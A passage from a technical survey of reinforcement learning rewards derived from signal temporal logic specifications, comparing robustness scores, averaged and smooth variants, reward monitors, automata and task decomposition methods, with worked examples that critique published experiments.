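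Suppose that one policy always reaches the edge of the goal and scores 0.5. Another reaches the deepest cell one time in ten, scoring 1.5, and otherwise stops just outside the goal, scoring −0.5. The first policy always satisfies the formula and has the higher expected score, 0.5 against −0.3. But the approximate objective selects the second, because a tenth of $e^{75}$ is far more than eight times $e^{25}$. This choice lowers the expected score by 0.8, far more than the theorem's bound of 0.04. For "always", the error is in the opposite direction, and the reward $-e^{-\beta\rho}$ makes the agent too cautious about rare, severe violations.

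In the experiments by Aksaray and colleagues, an agent moved on a small grid, where each move went as intended with probability 0.93. They compared training on robustness with training on the probability of satisfaction, for which they replaced each window's score with 1 or 0. They did not include a hand-made reward in the comparison.

In the first task, the agent had to reach a corner region of a 36-cell grid within seven steps. After 1,700 training episodes, both agents succeeded in at least 99.9% of 1,000 test runs. The agent trained on robustness usually went on to the deepest cell, for a mean score of 1.497, while the other averaged 0.523. Their success rates differed more in the patrol task, on a 16-cell grid. After 2,000 episodes, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 runs and the other in 73.2%. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial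 credit that robustness gives. With rewards of 1 and 0, a window that almost completes the patrol gets no more reward than one that comes nowhere near.

Later evidence for partial credit is weaker. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used the same construction, also with $\beta = 50$, but sought tolerance to delays as well. On a similar patrol, both objectives led to success in about 65% of runs after 10,000 episodes, although the learning curves suggest that robustness may have sped up training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta$ makes the two rewards almost the same, because $e^{\beta x}$ is huge for positive $x$ and close to 0 for negative $x$. That explanation suits "eventually" better than the patrol, whose outer operator is "always", because the patrol's reward still distinguishes a slight violation from a severe one.

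This method's main unsolved problem was the size of the window. On the patrol grid, 16 cells give 676 possible windows of three states. Wang and colleagues note that a general formula requires a window as long as its entire horizon. Reach-always-avoid is such a formula because it has two outer operators. On the same grid, a window covering the patrol's full 14-step mission would have more than seven trillion possible values.

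### One score for the whole episode

In a 2017 robotics conference paper, Li and colleagues set out to train robot arms, whose positions and speeds are continuous and so can't all be listed in a table. They accepted the sparse reward and chose a learning algorithm that could work with it.

They also defined their own language, truncated linear temporal logic. Its predicates are numerical, as in STL, but it applies to finite runs of any length and its operators need no time limits. STL, as they describe it, requires a time limit on every temporal operator, so a designer specifying "put a beer in the fridge" would have to guess how long it takes to open the door and place the bottle. A bad guess could make a feasible task impossible. Their language also has a "then" operator, written T. The formula A T B is true if B happens at some step and A was true at least once before it.

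The learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, compares whole runs. In each round, the robot makes a batch of runs with random variations in its actions. Run $i$, with score $R_i$, gets a weight proportional to $e^{R_i/\eta}$, and the new policy is the weighted average of the variations. The algorithm chooses $\eta$ so that the policy changes only a little each round. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a run that scores 0.1 gets about seven times the weight of one that scores −0.1. The policy has separate parameters for each time step, so it can perform a sequence by timing alone, without recording which parts it has finished.

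Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-joint arm. The first task was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, written as F G(at goal) ∧ G(clear of obstacles). In the second, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. Episodes lasted 200 steps in the first task and 500 in the second.

The baselines were the two kinds of hand-made reward described earlier. One gave fixed amounts for goals and collisions, and the other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by grid search. Li and colleagues trained both with the same algorithm, and also with a version that uses the rewards at each step. On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did clearly better, and the reward with fixed amounts never led to a useful policy.

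These comparisons scored the agents by robustness, which favours the agent that trained on it. Li and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a positive score guarantees a completed task, while the meaning of the other rewards depends on their coefficients. But they plotted average scores and did not report how often each policy completed the simulated tasks.

A test on a real robot avoids that problem. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster, under the formula

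$$G\,\neg(\text{table} \vee \text{toaster}) \wedge F\,\text{slot} \wedge (\text{closed}\ U\ \text{slot}) \wedge G(\text{slot} \rightarrow X\,G\,\text{open}).$$

The hand must never hit the table or the toaster and must eventually reach the slot. The gripper must stay closed until the hand reaches the slot and be open from the next step on. Training took 80 rounds of ten episodes, each about six seconds long, or roughly 80 minutes of motion. The manually designed baseline reward was a weighted sum of the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper's error. Its target for the gripper switched from "closed" to "open" once the hand had come within 3 centimetres of the slot.

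The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials, while the baseline policy failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to robustness, because Li and colleagues tuned the baseline's weights by hand and could not search them exhaustively on a physical robot. The difficulty of tuning weights is also a reason to use a reward with fewer of them.

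The gripper's position runs from 0 to 100, so Li and colleagues rescaled its margins by hand to match the others. They also removed the toaster during training and let the arm pass through the space it had occupied, with a penalty that grew with depth. They credit the success to the minimum in the score, which makes the robot work on whichever part of the task is currently worst. They add that the minimum also makes the reward sensitive to the scales of the margins, so the robot may end up working on only one part.

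### Scoring short stretches of a run

In 2019 Balakrishnan and Deshmukh criticized both earlier methods in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*. They objected that the number of state windows grows exponentially with the formula's horizon, and that a score at the end of an episode affects all the states in it equally. As a compromise, they cut the run into short slices and rewarded each state with the formula's score from that state to the end of its slice. The agent can learn from a slice only once it is complete, but any learning algorithm can use the rewards.

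Balakrishnan and Deshmukh drop the outermost "always" or "eventually" before computing these scores, so G φ and F φ produce the same rewards, although one task is usually much harder than the other. The exponential rewards of 2016 differ between the two formulas. For plain avoid, G q, the reward at each step is the current safety margin, so the first pair of runs in the table is a counterexample to this method too.

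The first experiment was the pole on a cart. The usual reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent can collect this reward while the cart drifts slowly to one side, because the episode ends before the cart reaches the limit. The formula was stricter:

$$G\big(F(|\dot x| < 0.01) \wedge |\theta| < 2^\circ \wedge |x| < 0.5\big),$$

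where $\dot x$ is the cart's speed. Here Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used a variant of the score that replaces maxima and minima with sums and products and stays between 0 and 1. They trained two identical agents, one on each reward, with slices of 15 steps. The agent with the temporal logic reward kept the pole up for longer from early in training. Since the length of an episode is close to what the usual reward measures, the comparison does not favour the new method. It also does not show how often the agent met the 2° limit.

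The second experiment, with a simulated quadrotor, is harder to interpret. The drone had to get within 5 centimetres of a target within 5 seconds while turning at no more than 5° per second. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Papers from 2026 still use PPO with robustness rewards as a baseline. They compared the temporal logic reward with one from earlier work on quadrotors, a weighted sum of four errors. The agent with the temporal logic reward learned faster and reached a higher normalized reward. But each agent's curve shows its own reward, rescaled because the two rewards differ greatly in size, so the curves do not show which drone flew better.

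The slices were also short for this formula. One simulation step lasts 5 milliseconds, so a slice of 100 steps covers half a second, a tenth of the time the drone has to reach its target. A drone on course to arrive in three seconds therefore gets a negative reward for its distance, just like one standing still. Its reward does rise slightly as it gets closer, which may be enough to guide it.

In their poster on the same method, *Structured Rewarding using STL*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh are more cautious. They write that it doesn't guarantee a good policy on very complex systems, such as the quadrotor, and that performance may get worse as formulas grow. They blame the abrupt switching of minimum and maximum and suggest smoother versions of both.

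### Planning with a learned model

In 2020, Kapoor and colleagues removed the score from the learning step. They first let a simulated robot take random actions for 400 to 2,000 runs and trained a neural network to predict how the state changes after each action. The network therefore learns from the next state, which is available at every step, and can be used for any task in the same environment.

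The robot uses the formula only when it acts. At each step, an evolutionary search proposes sequences of actions, the network predicts the trajectory for each, and the search looks for the sequence whose trajectory has the highest robustness. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again. Because the planner scores complete predicted trajectories, it doesn't need to sum rewards or spread a final reward over earlier actions.

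For the cart and pole, the planner looked ten steps ahead and kept the pole up for all 200 steps of the standard test. The other four tasks gave these results, averaged over 30 runs:

| Task | Formula | Steps planned ahead | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car up a hill | F(x > 0.4) | 50 | 0.047 ± 0.001 |
| Move a robot hand to a point | F(within 0.1 on each axis) | 10 | 0.067 ± 0.006 |
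| Follow an erratic car | F G(15 < distance < 50) | 2 | 7.68 ± 5.47 |
| Park a car | F(within 0.02 on each axis) | 5 | 0.017 ± 0.004 |

The highest possible scores for the last three tasks are 0.1, 17.5 and 0.02, so the parked car was close to the centre of its space. The robot hand succeeded every time. On the hill task, Kapoor and colleagues also computed the usual reward, which the planner did not use. It averaged 89.06, just under the 90 at which the task counts as solved. They did not compare their controller with any other learner, so the results show that the method works on these tasks but not that it works better than the earlier methods.

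The planning horizon also limits what the formula can express. Because F G depends only on the last step of a finite run, a horizon of two steps turns "eventually stay at a safe distance forever" into "be at a safe distance two steps from now". That was enough for following a car, but a robot that must first drive away from its goal to get around a wall would need a longer horizon.

The planner also scores only the predicted future. For reach-reach, it would have no record that the robot had already visited one of the goals, so it could send the robot back there. Kapoor and colleagues criticize earlier methods for scaling badly to tasks with sequential goals, but none of their own five tasks has sequential goals, and their version of STL leaves out time limits.

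### Formulas with and without time limits

*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) packages the approach as a tool called STLGym, which generates the reward from a formula for simulations that follow the widely used OpenAI Gym interface. An engineer can therefore change the specification without writing a new reward function or changing the learning algorithm.

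The tool accepts operators with and without time limits. A formula with time limits needs a minimum number of steps before it can be fully scored. For example, G[0,10] F[0,5] p has no complete score until step 15, when the last of its five-step windows ends. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a dissertation with a chapter on the tool, Hamilton (2022) argues that time limits matter for systems that have to react within a given period, such as power systems.

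That chapter mixes the two conventions for timed "until". Its yes-or-no version checks safety only once the window opens, but its score checks safety from the start. A run can therefore satisfy the formula and still get a negative score, and an agent trained on the score learns the stricter task.

The experiments used a pendulum and a cart-pole, with some formulas taken from Balakrishnan and Deshmukh. Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson report that their agents satisfied specifications better than agents trained with traditional rewards, and that retraining existing agents with the tool brought them closer to satisfying a specification. One case study compares sparse and dense rewards, and another examines splitting a specification into parts and scaling them. Users can set weights, which default to 1, so some of the tuning that formulas were meant to replace is still possible and may be necessary.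 Hamilton contrasts this approach with reward machines, which switch reward functions depending on which states the agent has already reached.

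## Changing the score to give a better learning signal

Suppose a robot has to stay out of a hazard for three steps. Its safety margins are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on one run, and 0.5, 5 and 5 on another. Both runs score 0.5 under G q, because only the lowest margin counts. A learner that moves from the first run to the second gets no reward for improving two of the three steps. The same thing happens between subformulas. In the five-step run, for example, going deeper into the goal would not have raised the reach-always-avoid score.

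This effect is known as masking or shadowing. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, point out that it makes improvements hard to find by exploration. They ask for a shadow-lifting "and", meaning that wherever all its parts have the same nonzero score, raising any one of them should raise the result.

They also proved that no formula for "and" can have the correct sign, be smooth everywhere, and return x when all its parts score x. Suppose one part scores 0 and the other scores y > 0. The result must change sign as the first part passes zero, so by continuity it is 0. Starting with both parts at 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the result at 0. If the function is smooth there, raising both parts by a small ε has no first-order effect either, but the third condition requires the result to rise by ε.

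Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up some of the smoothness. When all parts are positive, their score is a weighted mean,

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-\nu d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu d_i}},\qquad d_i=\frac{x_i-x_{\min}}{x_{\min}},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest part and ν is a positive constant. A second formula covers violations. With ν = 3, margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.55. Margins of 0.5, 5 and 5 still score 0.50, because a part far above the lowest gets almost no weight. Shadow-lifting only concerns parts that are equal, so a score can have the property and still mask large differences.

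### Averages

The simplest fix is to score "always" by the mean margin over time. The two three-step runs then score 3.5 and 0.5. But the sign of the score no longer shows whether a run satisfies the formula, because the earlier avoid run has a mean of 1.1 despite its collision. To preserve G A = ¬F ¬A, "eventually" must also be scored by the mean margin, since minus the mean of the negated margins is the same mean. "Always safe" and "safe at some time" then get the same score.

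Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe several earlier scores that averaged over time but kept the minimum and maximum for "and" and "or". Masking between subformulas therefore remained. Their own score averages over both, and uses a different mean for satisfied and violated formulas. With all signals scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the "and" of n parts is

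$$\begin{cases}\sqrt[n]{(1+x_1)\cdots(1+x_n)}-1 & \text{if every } x_i>0,\\[4pt] \dfrac1n\sum_i \min(x_i,0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Always" applies the same rule to the steps of a run. "Or" and "eventually" use the mirror image of this rule, so "eventually" averages the positive parts and counts the others as zero.

The sign is still correct, since the first line is always positive and the second is always zero or negative. But the score jumps at the boundary. If one part scores 0.5 and the other rises from just below zero to just above it, the result goes from about 0 to 0.22. Masking also remains when the formula is violated, because satisfied parts count as zero.

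The score also changes what "eventually" rewards. One step in the goal during a ten-step window counts for a tenth of its margin, so the agent earns more by staying. Mehdipour and colleagues consider this an advantage, and for a noisy robot it can be. They planned routes through two regions with deadlines, once with this score and once with the log-sum-exp approximation, then added random noise to the planned actions. The log-sum-exp plan failed in 58% of simulations and theirs in 41%. Their plan spent two steps in the first region and three in the second, while the other spent one in each. Both plans came from gradient ascent on a known model, so the test shows the value of extra time in the regions but gives little evidence about learning.

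A disturbance smaller than the new score can violate an "always" formula, although Mehdipour and colleagues write that it cannot. Suppose a scaled signal is 0.2 above its threshold at one step and 1.0 above it at the next. Their definition halves these margins to 0.1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.28. Lowering the signal by 0.25 at the first step, which is less than the score, violates the formula. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the approach to continuous time and also proves that the sign of the score is correct.

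### A score without a reliable sign

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, chose smoothness over a correct sign. They started from the identity min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2 and extended it to n parts:

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i-\delta\,\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)}{n},\qquad \delta=x_{\max}-x_{\min}.$$

The error function erf rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, so a wide spread between the best and worst parts is penalized proportionally more than a narrow one. "Or" adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, and the temporal operators do the same over time. A smooth approximation replaces δ. Singh and Saha use μ = 0.3.

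They prove that the result is positive if all parts are positive, and negative if the sum of the parts is negative. If some parts are negative but the sum is positive, the result can have either sign. They argue that a reward doesn't need a correct sign, because an agent may learn good behaviour from a specification it can never satisfy.

Here are the scores for the earlier five-step run, with goal margins −3, −1, 2, 1, −2 and safety margins 2, 1, 0.5, 1, −1.

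| Score | Reach, F r | Avoid, G q | Reach-always-avoid, F r ∧ G q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied? | yes | no | no |
| Minimum and maximum | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean over time, minimum for "and" | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, margins divided by 4 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Singh and Saha | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Singh and Saha's score is positive for both formulas that the run violates. It also ranks the earlier pair of avoid runs in the wrong order. The run with the collision scores 0.62, while the run that stays clear at 0.5 throughout scores 0.5. So this score can bring back the trade-off that robustness was meant to remove.

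The formula also has the odd property that improving the best part lowers the reward once the spread exceeds about 1.8. Parts of 1, 1 and 3 score 1.26, but parts of 1, 1 and 4 score 1.20, and parts of 1, 1 and 10 score 1.00.

### Tests on simulated robots

Singh and Saha trained six simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and rewarded each step with the score over a recent window. The hopper's formula was typical:

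$$F_{[0,15]}(v>0.5)\wedge G_{[0,20]}(z>0.7\wedge|a|<1),$$

where v is forward speed, z is height and a is an angle. They tested each controller on 100 random seeds. The mean distances were:

| Robot | Min-max | Arithmetic-geometric | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.66 | 406.29 | 111.86 | 471.29 | 541.90 |
| Hopper | 12.08 | 12.72 | 0.02 | 13.99 | 17.25 |
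| Ant | 34.97 | 40.04 | 0.32 | 38.61 | 85.03 |
| Walker | 8.56 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −4.53 | 18.71 |
| Swimmer | −1.59 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.18 |
| Humanoid | 6.66 | 18.43 | 2.25 | 7.94 | 26.79 |

The new score led to the longest distance every time, and its controllers kept the safety condition in every test run except one by the swimmer. (The HalfCheetah has no safety condition.)

But none of the formulas requires the robot to travel far. Under the min-max score, a hopper whose speed margin already exceeds its safety margin gains nothing by going faster. Singh and Saha's score keeps rising with speed until the speed margin is about 1.8 above the safety margin. If we judge the controllers by their average min-max score, the new score's advantage disappears for the five robots with a safety condition. The walker trained on min-max averages 0.71 and the one trained on the new score 0.59. For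 the other four robots, the two differ by at most 0.02. Both swimmers average 0.37, although one of them drifts backwards, probably because the formula requires only a moment of forward speed in each window.

The best evidence for the new score comes from the HalfCheetah, whose formula is just F[0,10](v > 0.1). The agent trained on the new score averages 12.04 on the min-max score, against 7.30 for the agent trained on min-max directly. But even this result is uncertain, because in a separate test of longer training, Singh and Saha list a distance of 416.11 for the same robot, score and number of training steps. That distance would put the new score behind the score of Varnai and Dimarogonas.

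Two of the baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. Singh and Saha chose their own method's parameters by experiment but took the baselines' parameters from earlier papers, including β = 1 for log-sum-exp. With that value, the error over a window of 21 steps can reach log 21 ≈ 3, several times larger than most of the safety margins. For the arithmetic-geometric mean, they report a score of −2.01 when the hopper's three margins were −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90. That mean cannot fall below the lowest margin, so their implementation may differ from the published formula.

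Someone still has to choose the thresholds. In a variant of the hopper's formula, Singh and Saha required progress of more than 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 units within ten steps. The first two settings gave working controllers that covered 15.91 and 20.67 units. With the other two, the hopper made no progress and violated the safety condition in all 100 tests. An overly ambitious specification can therefore produce a controller that fails completely, which weakens the argument for ignoring the score's sign.

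A smaller comparison gave mixed results. In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021), Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues had a simulated seven-joint arm visit three regions in set time windows. They tuned nine movement parameters with general-purpose optimizers, not reinforcement learning. With Bayesian optimization, 12.7% of the trials satisfied the whole formula under the min-max score, compared with 20.0% under the arithmetic-geometric mean, 27.4% under the score of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and 9.9% under a score that averages over time. A different smooth score did best, at 29.9%. Dhonthi and colleagues add that the arithmetic-geometric mean needs normalized signals, which are hard to get for an arm because its workspace limits are complicated.

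### Reward monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the minimum and maximum but changes when the agent receives reward. It uses linear temporal logic on finite runs, with predicates that take values between 0 and 1. If a formula has value x, its negation has value 1 − x. For a pole on a cart, the predicate "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at the largest allowed angle.

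Their quantitative reward monitor is a small machine that runs alongside the environment. It stores running minima and maxima, and after every action it computes the formula's value on the run so far. The reward is that value times a weight. A designer can supply several formulas, each with its own weight, and the monitor adds up the rewards. If the run violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all further rewards with a fixed number that is zero or negative.

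Since the values are never negative, their sign can't show whether the formula was satisfied. With yes-or-no predicates, the value itself shows this, because it is exactly 1 or 0. With graded predicates, it may not. For example, if "at the goal" is 0.5 halfway there, a robot that gets halfway but never arrives still scores 0.5 on F(at the goal).

The identities of minimum and maximum hold for the value at each step, but the agent maximizes the sum of these values. Suppose one run keeps a safety value of 0.5 for five steps, while another has 0.9 for four steps and then crashes, with a value of 0. The running minimum gives the first run a total reward of 2.5 and the second 3.6, so the agent prefers the run that crashes. Reversing the order would require a fixed crash value below −1.1, which makes that value another penalty to tune.

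A policy needs the stored minima and maxima as input, along with the environment's state and the monitor's state. Adalat and Belardinelli also state that the two states are enough, but their proof does not account for the stored values. The monitor's state advances in the same way whatever the robot does, so for reach-reach it does not show which goal the robot has already visited.

They compared their monitor with a yes-or-no monitor and with a hand-made reward in 12 environments. They used Q-learning in the grid worlds and PPO elsewhere. The measure was task completion at the end of each episode, averaged over the whole of training:

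| Environment | Hand-made | Yes-or-no monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Cartpole | 44.67% | 30.92% | 33.34% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.33% | 84.38% | 84.95% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.78% | 7.43% | 14.43% |
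| Lunar Lander | 57.45% | 43.44% | 45.61% |
| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96% | 27.10% | 28.70% |
| Sokoban | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |

The quantitative monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 environments, but the hand-made reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine. Some hand-made rewards use information that the agent cannot observe, which gives them an advantage.

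The size of the gain from graded predicates is hard to judge from these figures because the two monitors often used different formulas, all listed in the extended version of *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025). In Acrobot, where the gap is largest, the quantitative monitor had an extra reward for speed and a weight of 50 on the goal instead of 10. Pendulum used the same formulas for both monitors, but the yes-or-no version of "upright" requires the pendulum to be exactly vertical, which almost never happens. Cartpole is a fairer comparison, with a gain of 2.4 percentage points.

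Adalat and Belardinelli used yes-or-no predicates for both monitors in four of the grid worlds, including Frozen Lake, because straight-line distances ignore obstacles and draw the agent into dead ends. In Cliff Walking, even using the length of the shortest safe path did not help, probably because tiles next to the cliff also earn high rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli expect the quantitative monitor to do at least as well as the other monitor when graded predicates are hard to write, but it did worse in Frozen Lake.

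### What the new scores give up

| Score | Sign decides satisfaction | Raising one of several equal parts helps | Smooth | Brackets in A ∧ B ∧ C don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | yes | no | no | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean over time, minimum for "and" | no | between steps only | no | yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | no | no |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | yes | mostly | no |
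| Singh and Saha | no | yes | yes | no |
| Quantitative monitor | depends on predicates | no | no | yes |

Log-sum-exp satisfies the formal definition of the second property, because at a point where n parts are equal, its slope in each of them is 1/n. However, Dhonthi et al. and Singh and Saha both list it as failing this property.

The last column matters to anyone who writes formulas, because brackets change how much each part counts. With the arithmetic-geometric mean, three parts that score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.37 when combined at once. If the first two are combined first, the result is 0.47, because the third part now has half the weight. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that this is unavoidable for a shadow-lifting "and" that returns x when all its parts score x. If brackets didn't matter, the duplicates in (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1) could be merged, and both would score the same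 as (1, 1.1). Raising the second part from 1 to 1.1 would then leave the score unchanged.

The lack of a score for "until" is a bigger gap. Mehdipour and colleagues define their score only for "always" and "eventually", and Singh and Saha don't define theirs for "until" either. An engineer could build a score for "until" from "and" and "or", but different ways of grouping the terms would give different rewards for the same reach-avoid task.

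Learning algorithms that rely on a Bellman equation need to compute each step's score from the next one's. The min-max score allows this, but with a mean the learner must also know how many steps remain, and with Singh and Saha's score it must know the largest and smallest margins as well.

A denser signal may well be worth these losses for a task like the HalfCheetah's, which has one operator and no safety condition. For a task with a hazard, a sensible compromise is to train on an averaged score but accept the controller only if it passes the min-max test, which Singh and Saha use for their safety checks. If the only problem is that the minimum has no usable gradient, the standard score can be smoothed instead of averaged. *GradSTL* (2025) does this, and proves in the proof assistant Isabelle that the unsmoothed score is sound and that the derivatives are correct.

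## Splitting a specification into stages

The scores described so far rate a run against the whole formula. Another approach simplifies the formula into a series of easier tasks before learning starts. These tasks may be equivalent to the formula, so that a run satisfies both or neither. They may be only sufficient, so that completing them satisfies the formula, but some runs that satisfy the formula don't complete them. Some methods guarantee neither equivalence nor sufficiency.

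### Separate tools for "eventually" and "always"

*A Task Decomposition Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest split. Its formulas join "eventually", "always" and "until" terms with "and", without nesting one temporal operator inside another. Every "always" becomes a constraint on the controller, and every "eventually" becomes part of the controller's objective. The method needs a model of the system and involves no learning.

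The constraint uses a control barrier function, a safety margin $b$ that must not fall too fast:

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha(b),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but the limit tightens as it approaches zero, so $b$ never becomes negative. The "eventually" part works like a spring that pulls the robot towards its goal. At each moment the controller weighs this pull against effort and picks the best action that the constraint allows.

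Until fits neither group, so Zhang and colleagues replace q U[a,b] r with G[a,b] q ∧ F[a,b] r. They call the replacement sufficient but not necessary, which is right when a = 0, where it amounts to using reach-always-avoid in place of reach-avoid. When a > 0, the replacement can be too weak, because their yes-or-no definition of until requires q to hold from the start, while the replacement requires it only from time a. In their example, a robot must avoid an obstacle until it reaches a region between seconds 100 and 150. The replacement would allow the robot to hit that obstacle at second 50.

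They tested the split on a simulated robot with three regions to reach and two obstacles to avoid:

| Method | Region 1 (40–60 s) | Region 2 (80–100 s) | Region 3 (100–150 s) | Path length | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as constraints | 57 | 96 | 148 | 37.7 | 0 |
| Robustness as the objective | 47 | never | 105 | 26.5 | 26 |
| Split | 41 | 79 | 121 | 31.0 | 0 |

With the split, the robot took a shorter path than with constraints alone and avoided the collision that occurred with robustness as the objective. It arrived at second 79, which counts only if it was still in the region at second 80. But the method doesn't force the robot to arrive on time, because a constraint can override the objective's pull toward the goal. If two windows overlap, the objective uses the smaller of the two current goal margins, which pulls the robot to a point between the goals. The method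 therefore guarantees the "always" part of the formula as long as some action meets the constraint, but it doesn't guarantee the whole formula.

### Temporal logic trees

Nested formulas need a more general split. *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues, 2024) computes, for each subformula, a set of states from which the system can satisfy it within a time horizon. The method starts with the predicates and works up to the whole formula.

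For q U r, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which the system can reach r's set while staying in q's. For G q, it computes the states from which every control takes the system out of q's set, and keeps all the others. "Or" takes the union of two sets and "and" takes their intersection.

The union is exact for "or", because a control that satisfies either subformula also satisfies the whole formula. The intersection can be too large for "and", because it may include states from which either subformula can be satisfied but not both together. For example, a robot with ten steps might have goal A six steps to its left and goal B six steps to its right. It can reach either goal, so its starting state is in both sets, but reaching both takes 18 steps. Engineers call this the leaking corner problem. Later work avoids it for some formulas by rewriting the conjunction as a single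 until.

Jiang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that goes through the tree and tracks whether each set is exact, possibly too large or possibly too small. Negation turns a set that may be too large into one that may be too small, and vice versa, so an intersection can be harmless inside a negation. They prove that if the final set may be too small but not too large, every state in it has a control that completes the task. This condition is only sufficient, because the task may also be achievable from some states outside the set. They also compute, at each moment, the full range of controls that keep the task achievable. For reach-reach, the check gives no guarantee.

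In one example, a simulated car has 30 seconds to park in one of two free spaces and can pass through the car park on the left or the right. The specification joins the two routes with "or", so the leaking corner problem does not arise. If something blocks the left route, the controller drops that branch of the tree and continues with the other. Building the tree took 65 seconds, and computing each set of allowed controls took 18 milliseconds. The car has only five state variables, and the method requires its equations of motion, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks.

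### A memory for the task

Without a model, an agent can still work in stages if it knows which part of the task it has finished. A finite automaton can record this using a small number of memory states, moving between them when certain predicates become true. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that also gives a reward for each move.

For "visit A, then B, avoid C", four memory states are enough:

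| Memory state | At A | At B | At C | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | → A done | stay | → failed | stay |
| A done | stay | → finished, reward 1 | → failed | stay |
| finished | end of episode | | | |
| failed | stay | stay | stay | stay |

All other moves give a reward of 0. Suppose the robot passes through floor, B, A, floor, B. The corresponding memory states are start, start, A done, A done, finished. The first visit to B doesn't count because the robot had not yet been to A. The robot needs to act differently on its two visits to the floor, and it can use the memory state to tell them apart.

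The agent treats its position and the memory state together as its state. The reward is then Markovian, and the usual Bellman equation applies. On the 16-cell patrol grid, this gives 64 combinations, far fewer than a window of past states would. Without discounting, the value of a policy is its probability of finishing the task.

This machine requires the robot to avoid C only until it reaches B, as in reach-avoid. For reach-always-avoid, the machine would have to keep checking for C after the robot reaches B, and give the reward at the end of the episode.

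### Distances between stages

A single reward at the end is still sparse. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023) add guidance with symbolic automata, whose transitions depend on numerical conditions such as x ≥ 4 ∧ y ≥ 4. Their basic reward is a constant $d_{\max}$ on entering the accepting state, and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is $d_{\max}$ times the probability of success, so a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. This holds for automata that stay in an accepting state once they reach it.

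The guidance comes from a potential $\Phi$, which estimates the distance still to travel. It is the distance from the agent to the next region, plus the distance from that region to the one after it, and so on. The distance to a region is zero inside the region, and outside it is the absolute value of the robustness margin. If a robot must reach A and then B, and it is 5 units from A, which is 7 units from B, then $\Phi = 12$. A unit step towards A lowers $\Phi$ to 11 and earns a reward of 1.

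Over an episode, these extra rewards add up to $\Phi$ at the start minus $\Phi$ at the end. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. But that requires $\Phi$ to be zero at the end of every episode, and they set it to zero only for successful ones. A failed episode that ends near the goal therefore earns more than one that ends far away, so the agent may accept a lower chance of success in order to end closer to the goal when it fails. Setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end of failed episodes as well would fix this.

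Tests of the distance-based reward used Q-learning on grids where the robot slipped sideways on 10% of its moves. In the hardest task, the robot had to visit three corners of a 25-by-25 grid in order. The distance-based reward relatively quickly led to runs that satisfied the specification. The agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 training iterations with either the sparse reward or an earlier reward based on the number of stages left. The window method of Aksaray and colleagues needed too many states to run at all.

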